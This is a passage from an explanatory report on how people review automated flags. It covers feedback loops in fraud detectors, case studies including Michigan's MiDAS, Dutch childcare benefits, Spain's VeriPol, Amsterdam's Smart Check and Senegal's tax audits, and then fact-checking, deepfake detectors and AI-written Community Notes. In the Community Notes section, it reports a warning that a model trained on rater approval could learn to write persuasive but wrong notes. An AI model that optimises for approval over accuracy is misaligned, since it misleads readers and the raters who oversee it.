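Offices often fill this gap with the reviewers' own verdicts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that uses the outcome of each investigation both to measure its success rate and to create new training examples. If the detector's flag influenced the verdict, the detector is partly learning from its own output.

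The insurer's records can become misleading. If, as before, reviewers uphold 80 of the 90 correct flags and wrongly uphold 45 of the 495 false alarms, the office's files will contain 125 "frauds", of which 45 (36%) are honest claimants. The files will also list 20 real frauds as honest, because reviewers cleared ten and the detector never flagged the other ten.

| | Truth | According to the files |
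|---|---|---|
| Frauds among 10,000 claims | 100 | 125 |
| Precision of the flags | 15% | 21% |
| Frauds with no flag | 10 | 0 |

If reviewers upheld every flag, the detector's precision would appear to be 100% in the files. The more reviewers defer to the detector, the more accurate it looks and the less reason its developers have to fix it. Retraining it on these files would also train it to classify claims like those of the 45 honest people as fraudulent.

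Different reviewers may also label the same claim differently. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that this disagreement makes the training data less certain.

Keeping the two sources of labels apart is a partial remedy. The credit-card system trains one classifier on investigators' recent verdicts and another on labels that arrive later, then combines their weighted scores. The recent verdicts help it respond to new kinds of fraud, while the later labels include frauds that customers reported. An insurer could also record how it learned each outcome, so that a forged invoice counts for more than a reviewer's impression, and could prefer judgements that reviewers made before they saw the flag.

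### Reviewing some unflagged claims

Of these measures, only random review of unflagged claims can reveal what the detector misses. The insurer can review fewer claims by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, if it records each claim's chance of selection. With the higher threshold, 9,831 claims have no flag and 30 of them are fraudulent. The insurer would have to pick about 1,640 of these at random to include five frauds, but only 104 if it picked from the 416 claims just below the threshold.

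Reviewers will overlook some of the frauds in such a sample, because this is where fraud is rarest. Inserted cases can help to correct the count:

estimated frauds = frauds found / (share of claims sampled × share of inserted frauds caught)

If reviewers find four frauds in a quarter of the 416 claims and catch 80% of the known frauds inserted among them, the estimated total is 4 / (0.25 × 0.8) = 20 frauds. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the office would need to combine several months of results.

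Samples like these will still miss most new schemes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* recommends that experienced investigators also search for fraud themselves. This makes sense because they can follow a tip or an odd pattern that the detector misses. What they find is useful for training, but unlike a random sample, it can't be used to estimate how much fraud the office is missing.

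### Limiting the caseload

The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. The review of intensive-care nurses links heavy workloads to ignored alarms, and the pathology experts described earlier made larger errors under time pressure. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which suggests that breaks or more varied work could help.

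Giving reviewers more time per case may do little by itself. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed. Those people had only an image to look at, whereas a fraud reviewer can use the time to call a garage or compare invoices. Extra time is more likely to help if the office expects reviewers to make such checks.

An office that sets a limit must also decide what to do with the claims that exceed it. If each review takes 20 minutes, the insurer's 585 flags need 195 hours of work. A team with 100 hours could spend 10 minutes on every claim, or spend the full 20 minutes on each of the 300 highest-scoring claims and pay the rest without review. The second choice is better if the detector ranks claims well, as the one in the simulated bank did. The higher threshold would cut the work to about 56 hours, leaving 44 hours to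 review inserted cases and samples of unflagged claims.

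## What has happened in fraud offices where people review flags?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers know which cases are deceptive. Fraud offices seldom know this, and outsiders usually learn about the offices' mistakes only when auditors, journalists or courts reopen the files, as they have for systems in Michigan, the Netherlands and Spain. All of these were government systems, since banks and insurers rarely publish figures on their mistakes.

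### Unemployment benefits in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Michigan Public (2015), a public radio network, reported that the program compared what claimants had written with what their employers had reported and flagged any mismatch. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency then often issued a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was four times the amount the agency believed it had overpaid, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

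Most of the automatic findings were wrong. The state reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found a 93% error rate among those the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Another review, of 40,195 such cases, put the rate at 85%. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Honest people may be more likely to appeal, but the agency's own review found a similar error rate, so this bias was probably small. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

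The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. It then re-examined about 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified fraud but staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An Associated Press (2017) report from the same day put the reversal rate at about 44%.

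It is hard to believe that human involvement halved the error rate, as it appears to have done. Suppose staff started with the same mix of flags as the computer, 7% of them right. If 52.5% of their 28,000 findings were correct, they found 14,700 real frauds, which would have required at least 210,000 flags. That is nearly four times the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged in the whole period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Even if 15% of the flags were right, staff would have needed 98,000. The cases that reached staff therefore probably contained more real fraud from the start, or the agency used a different standard when it re-examined them. The agency's phrase, "some level of staff involvement", could also cover anything from a full investigation to a clerk posting a letter.

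The agency attributed 72% of the reversals to quarterly wage information that it had averaged. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Spread evenly over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker seems to have been earning money while claiming to be unemployed. A staff member who looked at the averaged figure would have seen the same false sign of fraud that the computer flagged, but a call to the employer would have shown that the worker earned the wages before claiming benefits.

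If the agency had never averaged wages, there would have been 1,924 reversals among 9,506 findings, an error rate of about 20% instead of 47.5%. This assumes that averaging was the only fault in these cases. On these figures, a bad rule caused most of the errors that staff failed to stop.

The data were also incomplete. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that the agency often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. Reviewers can't correct such a fault by reading the file more carefully, because the missing information isn't in it.

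The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017 (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used an algorithm to score applications for risk. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications without being told the reasons for the scores, so they had no way of noticing that one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

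*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review and two partners that the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

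The rules made a wrong flag much more dangerous. For years the tax authority treated the benefit as all or nothing, so parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole amount. Suppose honest parents must produce 12 monthly invoices and have an independent 5% chance of failing to produce each one. About 46% will be missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). An official who isn't told why a file was flagged and searches it for anything wrong would then "confirm" nearly half of the false alarms, and the office's records would make the algorithm look far more accurate than it was.

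The algorithm was only one part of the scandal. Investigators also suspected entire childcare agencies and then pursued the parents who used them. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, tax officials, lawmakers and the courts. Giving officials reasons for the flags might not have been enough, since the payment-fraud analysts described earlier made no better decisions with them. But reasons would have let an official, a parent or a judge object to the algorithm's use of citizenship.

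*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on how people respond to advice in public decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Their answers may therefore be poor evidence of how officials behaved before it.

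### False robbery reports in Spain

In 2018 Spain's national police introduced VeriPol, a program that estimated from the wording of a robbery report whether the robbery had happened. One aim was to catch people who falsely report a phone stolen to claim the insurance, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*.

*Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), by the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio, describes how Veripol worked. Its developers, who included a police officer, trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. Veripol was more likely to classify a report as false if it contained words such as "lawyer", "insurance" or "barely", and as true if it mentioned a bus or a number plate. Researchers at the University of Valencia pointed out that police officers had written the reports, so the program judged an officer's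 account instead of the complainant's words.

Officers could follow up a flag by questioning the complainant. In a pilot in Malaga and Murcia in June 2017, complainants confessed in 83.54% of the reports that VeriPol marked as false. A confession is usually better evidence than a reader's impression, but a flag may lead officers to press harder, and some people confess to things they haven't done. The figure also covers only flagged reports, so it doesn't measure how many false reports VeriPol missed.

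The pilot's success may not have carried over to ordinary use, because precision depends on how many reports are false. The Valencia researchers criticised VeriPol's premise that 57% of reports of violent robbery are false, a figure derived from the large number of unsolved robberies. In 2019 the police analysed 49,702 reports with VeriPol and concluded, using the program together with other means, that 2,338 were false, or 4.7%. The true share was presumably higher, since some lies go undetected. Suppose VeriPol was right on 90% of both true and false reports, in line with the accuracy of more than 90% that the police announced:

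| Share of reports that are false | Share of VeriPol's flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 31% |
| 36% | 84% |
| 57% | 92% |

On these assumptions, the pilot's result is consistent with about a third of the reports being false. If the real share was close to 5%, most of the people officers questioned because of a flag were telling the truth.

In 2022 the police analysed only 3,762 reports and concluded that 511 of them (13.6%) were false. Officers may have become better at using VeriPol, or may have used it only on reports they already doubted. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the police have not published how many reports VeriPol flagged or how often officers overruled it. The Valencia researchers also found no protocol for using it and no information about training, and the Vigo police station had to stop using it because its officers lacked training.

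The police abandoned VeriPol in October 2024. The interior ministry said this was because VeriPol's results are not valid in court, so the decision doesn't show whether the program worked. When Civio asked how many reports VeriPol had analysed and flagged, the ministry refused to release the figures.

### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these mistakes with Smart Check, a program that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city tested it for bias, consulted outside experts and chose a type of model that lets people see why it flagged an application. But the city abandoned the program after a pilot in 2023.

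People made every decision after the flag. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether the flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department decided whether to pay. Staff had training and written instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much. They could also refer unflagged applications for investigation.

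In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, it flagged more people than the old process did and was no better at finding the right ones. Being flagged mattered to applicants even if the city eventually paid them, because investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes.

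Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that obtained the model and test results from the city, points to the threshold. The city had trained the model on past investigations, in which more than half of the applications deserved investigation. Among ordinary applications, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. Smart Check flagged everything that scored above 0.56. If the scores were calibrated for an even mix and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponded to odds of:

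(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096 to 1

That is a chance of about 9%. For a real chance of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The extra flags therefore came partly from an error in how the city used the scores, which Lighthouse Reports considers easy to fix.

In tests before the pilot, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. The city gave some training examples more weight and others less until the difference almost disappeared. In the pilot, however, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely than men.

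Whether a model is biased also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

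By the first three measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When the true rates differ between groups, improving one of these measures makes at least one of the others worse.

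Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model was in the pilot. The city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to the caseworkers, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the model did replace it, the city had to compare the model's results with the caseworkers' results on earlier applications, and any change in who was applying would have affected the comparison.

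### Why a bad outcome doesn't identify the cause

Each office learned something about its errors, but none of the figures separates the detector's part from the reviewers':

| System | What is known about errors | How it is known | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 93% of the reviewed automatic findings and 47.5% of those with staff involvement were wrong | The agency re-examined its own findings | Whether staff reduced errors or received better cases |
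| Dutch childcare benefits | Nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused | Inquiries after the scandal | How many accusations began with a score, and how many false alarms officials cleared |
| VeriPol | Complainants confessed in 83.54% of flagged cases in the pilot | Police questioned the complainants | How many unflagged reports were false, and how often officers overruled the program |
| Smart Check | More flags, with about the same share deserving investigation | City staff checked flagged applications | How caseworkers would have judged the same applications |

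Suppose an insurer discovers that it has wrongly refused 100 drivers' claims. The refusals look the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the detector flagged too many honest people, it needs a new threshold. If reviewers upheld flags that they should have cleared, they need different working conditions. If the detector and the reviewers both worked as intended under a rule that refuses any claim with a missing receipt, the insurer needs a fairer rule.

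The insurer could find out by varying one thing at a time. If it hid the flag from reviewers on a random sample of claims, any difference between their decisions on those claims and on the rest would come from the flag. If a second team decided the same claims under a more lenient rule, the insurer would see how much harm its current rule does. Re-examining old refusals, as Michigan did, can't replace these tests. It also can't find missed frauds, because it covers only people the office has already accused.

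Some offices do not even collect the figures in the table. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

According to a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, described in the Tax, Wealth, and Risk Management Graduate Program Blog, the Internal Revenue Service uses models to select tax returns and has experts review the results. To learn whether this review helps, the service would need to compare the audits that experts approve with a random sample of those they reject.

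### Tax audits in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Senegal's national tax authority that included the kind of comparison the other records lack. Tax inspectors chose half of the firms in the annual audit programme as usual, and an algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose. Those audits uncovered 47% less tax evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

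The algorithm was a formula that inspectors could understand. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the project, explains it. Some indicators compared a firm's tax declaration with outside records, such as customs data or payments from the state. Others compared it with similar firms, for example to find unusually low profit margins. The researchers gave the outside records more weight, because a low margin may only mean that business is bad. They then added up the indicators over four years, ranked firms within each tax office and selected the highest-ranked.

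Bachas and colleagues attribute the inspectors' success to their expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Outside records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In preliminary results from 2022, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to find evasion at firms with such records and less likely at firms without them. An inspector may know a firm's owner, its trade or its reputation, none of which appears in a tax return.

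The amount of money found also mattered, not just the number of evaders. Inspectors preferred large firms, while the algorithm treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk. In the preliminary data, the firms that inspectors chose declared 53% more turnover than those the algorithm chose. If both groups hid the same share of their turnover, auditing the algorithm's firms would uncover about 35% less money (1 − 1/1.53), even though the algorithm was equally good at finding evaders. An algorithm designed to find the most money would have chosen different firms, but the data would still have limited its results. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

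Inspectors may also have worked harder on their own choices. The researchers marked the algorithm's cases "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets, and inspectors could leave them unopened. Superiors urged inspectors to treat both kinds of case equally, but the experiment did not change their pay or career incentives, so they could put less effort into the algorithm's cases. The experiment therefore measures the algorithm's choices together with the inspectors' willingness to pursue them. Testing the choices alone would require hiding who made them. The combined result is more useful to a tax authority that must rely on the same inspectors, because staff may ignore even a good list.

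The researchers also tested whether giving inspectors information would help. For some desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, they supplied the combined data on the firm, and for others the three main reasons for suspicion. In the preliminary results, inspectors with this information were more likely to start an audit but did not recover more money.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, while the later version put it at 47%. For the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the later version's code and reproduced every table and chart in the main text. This confirms the calculations but not the choices behind them.

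### Where officials' knowledge matters

Officials' knowledge can also improve the way an office divides its work. In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment with the national environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not follow that pattern. In the simulated bank described earlier, the mixed team also gained nothing from software that learned which analyst should get each case. An insurer whose manager knows which analysts handle staged accidents well might lose something by automating the assignment of cases.

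Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result to the one on tax audits. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared ways of valuing property for tax. Algorithms did better than officials, and methods that left officials no discretion did better than mixed ones. The researchers found that the officials' errors came from limited knowledge, not from collusion with owners. Inspectors who choose audits draw on what they have learned about particular firms, whereas the officials who valued property had little such knowledge to add. Before an office lets reviewers overrule its detector, it should therefore find out what information about a case they have that the detector lacks.

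## How do fact-checkers and moderators work with detectors?

Fact-checkers and content moderators judge public statements, whose truth can be harder to settle than that of an insurance claim. A driver either stopped at a red light or didn't, even if the insurer never finds out. But a politician's statement about migration may use accurate figures and still mislead, and the facts about a breaking event may not be known yet.

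The results also differ. A fraud reviewer gives reasons to one claimant, while a fact-checker publishes a verdict for strangers, some of them hostile. Moderators remove, hide or label posts, and usually have far more waiting than anyone could read. Mistakes can damage a speaker's reputation, silence someone who broke no rule or, as in the headline experiment described earlier, lead readers to doubt true news. But because the work is public, anyone who knows better can point out an error, whereas a fraud reviewer may never hear of one.

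### A fact-checker's four steps

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024 for *Show Me the Work* (2025). All ten chose a claim, looked for evidence, reached a verdict and wrote it up, and at each step some of them used software.

Fact-checkers find claims worth checking by watching social media and taking tips from the public. Six of the ten used programs that monitor posts or live debates. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, gives examples from the British organisation Full Fact and Argentina's Chequeado, and reports that newsrooms regard this use as a clear success. Mistakes do little harm because a person discards a poor suggestion in seconds. The people interviewed rarely asked how the programs worked, though a Nigerian journalist had worked out that one program favoured sentences with figures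 or words like "highest". Such a program could miss a false claim phrased differently, so tips from the public are still useful.

Fact-checkers' main work is finding evidence. They want primary sources such as court records, official statistics and original footage, because a news article already contains someone's interpretation. Most automated fact-checking systems rely on the secondary sources that fact-checkers avoid, including news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks. The people interviewed used narrower tools to work out where a photograph was taken or whether an account was a bot. Some had tried chatbots, and one, a Ukrainian journalist, got wrong answers about public figures. They found chatbots more useful for searching a long document they had already chosen. Several also found that tools worked badly in languages other than English or with African accents.

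Fact-checkers usually reach a verdict as a group. In one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears. Few of the people interviewed wanted software to decide whether a claim was true. This reluctance has some support in an earlier evaluation cited by Warren and colleagues. Professional journalists found that a tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that only 58% of the evidence it retrieved was relevant.

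Fact-checkers use chatbots to edit and summarise when they write up the result, especially if English is not their first language. They also describe each step so that readers can repeat it. Some avoid paid tools because readers could not use them to check the result.

### What fact-checkers ask of the software

Fact-checkers want software to meet the standard they set for themselves. They want a link to every source so they can check whether it supports the conclusion. They also want to know which searches the program ran and why it kept some results and dropped others. One journalist who was given a 20-page academic paper to explain a tool doubted that any journalist would understand it.

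They also want the software to state what is missing, so that they know whom to call next. A confidence score alone did not help much, and one person asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another would accept "70% sure" if the program added a reason, such as that the key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Seven of the ten also wanted to know where a tool came from, especially what data it was trained on, so that they could guess where it would fail.

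People disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what the model actually did. Some would accept a simplified account that readers could follow, while others feared that the program would make up an account of its method. The disagreement matters less when the explanation points to something people can check. If a tool marks the second when a speaker's lips stop matching the sound, a journalist can watch that second, however the model reached its result.

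The help people ask for in interviews may not make them more accurate. The payment-fraud analysts described earlier preferred real explanations to fake ones but did not make better decisions with them. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which written explanations helped lay people recognise false information but did not help journalists. The request for sources has better support, since selected quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy in the Google DeepMind experiment.

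### Deepfake detectors in the newsroom

Fact-checkers who distrust automated verdicts on claims still use detectors for images, video and sound, because they can no longer rely on their own eyes. Warren and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers who had uploaded files to services such as Hive Moderation, DeepFake-O-Meter and TrueMedia, which often return a percentage with the verdict. An Indian fact-checker said that when he was about half sure something was AI-generated, a confident result from the tool made him more confident.

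Five of the ten compared several tools, looked for a better copy of the video or cross-checked in other ways. Agreement between tools can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the tools may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three detectors flags 80% of fakes and 20% of real videos, and a video is equally likely to be real or fake. If one detector flags it, the chance that it is fake is 80%. If all three flag it and their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is fake are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a chance of about 98%. If the detectors always fail on the same videos, the chance is still 80%. For detectors trained on similar material, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

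Trying tools until one confirms a suspicion makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 20% of real videos, the chance that at least one flags a given real video is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A newsroom can avoid this bias by choosing its tools beforehand and recording every result, including those that disagree.

Most verification doesn't depend on a detector's score. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that newsrooms combine the score with checks on who first posted the file, how it spread, what its metadata show and whether independent sources confirm the event. The review also recommends provenance records such as Content Credentials, which attach a file's history to it. These records help with the liar's dividend, in which someone caught on a genuine recording calls it a fake. A detector's failure to flag the recording is weak evidence against that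 claim, and a record that starts at the camera is much stronger.

Many tools never reach journalists because researchers publish them as models that take technical skill to run. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes an assistant that its developers designed with journalists and fact-checkers to address this problem. It is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 active users. That figure reflects demand for such tools but doesn't measure whether they improve verdicts.

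### How Community Notes decides what to show

X, formerly Twitter, leaves fact-checking to its users. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar systems.

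The main part of X's algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, from four quantities:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is the part of its ratings that the other terms don't explain. If right-leaning raters like a note and left-leaning raters dislike it, the viewpoint term explains most of the ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 and must pass several other tests.

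The score also depends on how many people rate the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the algorithm in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If a note has *k* ratings, and *r* is their average after the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint, then:

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

A note with 50 ratings therefore needs an average of 0.47 to reach 0.40, one with 20 ratings needs 0.58, and one with 10 needs 0.76. With five ratings it would need 1.12, which is more than the highest possible rating. This protects against a few friends voting together, but it can delay good notes for a long time. Only about 9% of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

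### Letting software write the notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and language models should both write notes but only people should rate them. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. They argued that readers' trust in a note depends on who judges it rather than who drafts it. They also suggested training models on the ratings to teach them what people with different views find helpful.

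Li and colleagues warned that, under their proposal, a model trained to win approval might learn to write convincing notes that are wrong. The volume of drafts might also overwhelm the raters, and human writers might lose interest. To help raters, they suggested having one AI argue against a note and another defend it. They also suggested reusing approved notes on similar posts.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 latest drafts, including working links in at least 95% of them. After that, its daily limit depends on its record:

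hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

An AI writer's hit rate is the share of its notes that appear minus the share that are rejected. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% appear and 9.0% are rejected, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

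Within a year, software was writing many of the Community Notes on X. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, the news site Indicator found. In June, the Community Writer, which X's Community Notes team runs, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

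The Community Writer is also fast. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time, excluding cases where it later deleted its note. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human draft and 30% had no AI draft. Miller and colleagues interpret the lack of human drafts as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's. But some people may instead have stopped writing notes or never seen the post.

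### Are the AI notes better?

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that, overall, 18.0% of AI notes appeared between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human ones. The gap may partly reflect the choice of posts, because AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have requested a note and can skip the hard ones.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes appeared 18% of the time and the AI notes 13%. However, the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

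To allow for this, Li and Bakker analysed the individual ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still averaged higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Raters credited AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. Among ratings that were less than fully favourable, 15% called the AI note argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. But raters called the two kinds incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%), so there is no sign in these ratings that the AI notes were more accurate.

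The most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. R Street Institute describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, and they struggle with irony. They also label posts as manipulated media more often than human writers do (39% against 13%), which does not show that the labels are correct. R Street Institute suggests that AI is naturally better at spotting altered images, but Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for their AI writer on posts about AI-generated content.

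All these comparisons rely on raters' approval, which a persuasive but wrong note would also win. The danger has grown since X's team began training one of the Community Writer's models on what raters previously found helpful. Earlier research found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. As a partial safeguard, when a post has images or video, another model compares it with screenshots of the sources the Community Writer's note cites. If the note says that a video is old footage, the source must contain the same video. Regular expert audits of a random sample of visible notes would show whether the notes raters approve are still accurate.

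### Too few raters

The shortage of ratings is as serious as Li and colleagues feared. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for a note to appear. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every main test except the score. About a third would have reached the required score if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had.

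AI notes use raters' time more efficiently than human notes. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each AI note that appeared and 908 for each human one. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of visible notes with 22% of the ratings, about a quarter as many ratings per visible note as everyone else combined. It needs fewer ratings partly because it avoids posts that few people see. After three ratings, it also starts to predict whether a note will become visible, and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. This saves effort, but a few early raters may lead it to delete a note that others would have found helpful.

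Asking people to improve drafts takes more of their time. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and revises in response to suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that raters scored the final versions higher than the first. But only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the Collaborative Notes had five or fewer raters across all versions. Each revision counts as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues recommend carrying some of the earlier ratings forward.

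Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945, and a sample of raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm chose. Among notes that both methods published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Requiring fewer ratings could make manipulation easier, so a note must also qualify after one more strongly negative rating.

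It is less clear whether AI is driving human writers away. Indicator reports that the programme's worldwide community shrank in 2025, but AI writers arrived only that September. R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable until March 2026, before AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes.

### Rules that moderators set in advance

Moderators often have too many posts to judge each one. The triage described earlier uses the model's score to decide which cases people review. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tests an alternative in which people decide beforehand which kinds of post the model may act on.

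In their version, people choose keywords, and the software reports a comment only if it contains one of them and the model classifies it as toxic. The word "you", for example, would be a poor filter on its own, but it could work here because a model may be good at telling insults that contain it from ordinary sentences that do.

The researchers asked 240 online workers to write at least ten such rules each. The workers first searched real comments, and most groups also saw the model's predictions. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, like those the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, where the model was much less accurate. Even at a very strict threshold, only 58% of its flags on Reddit were correct.

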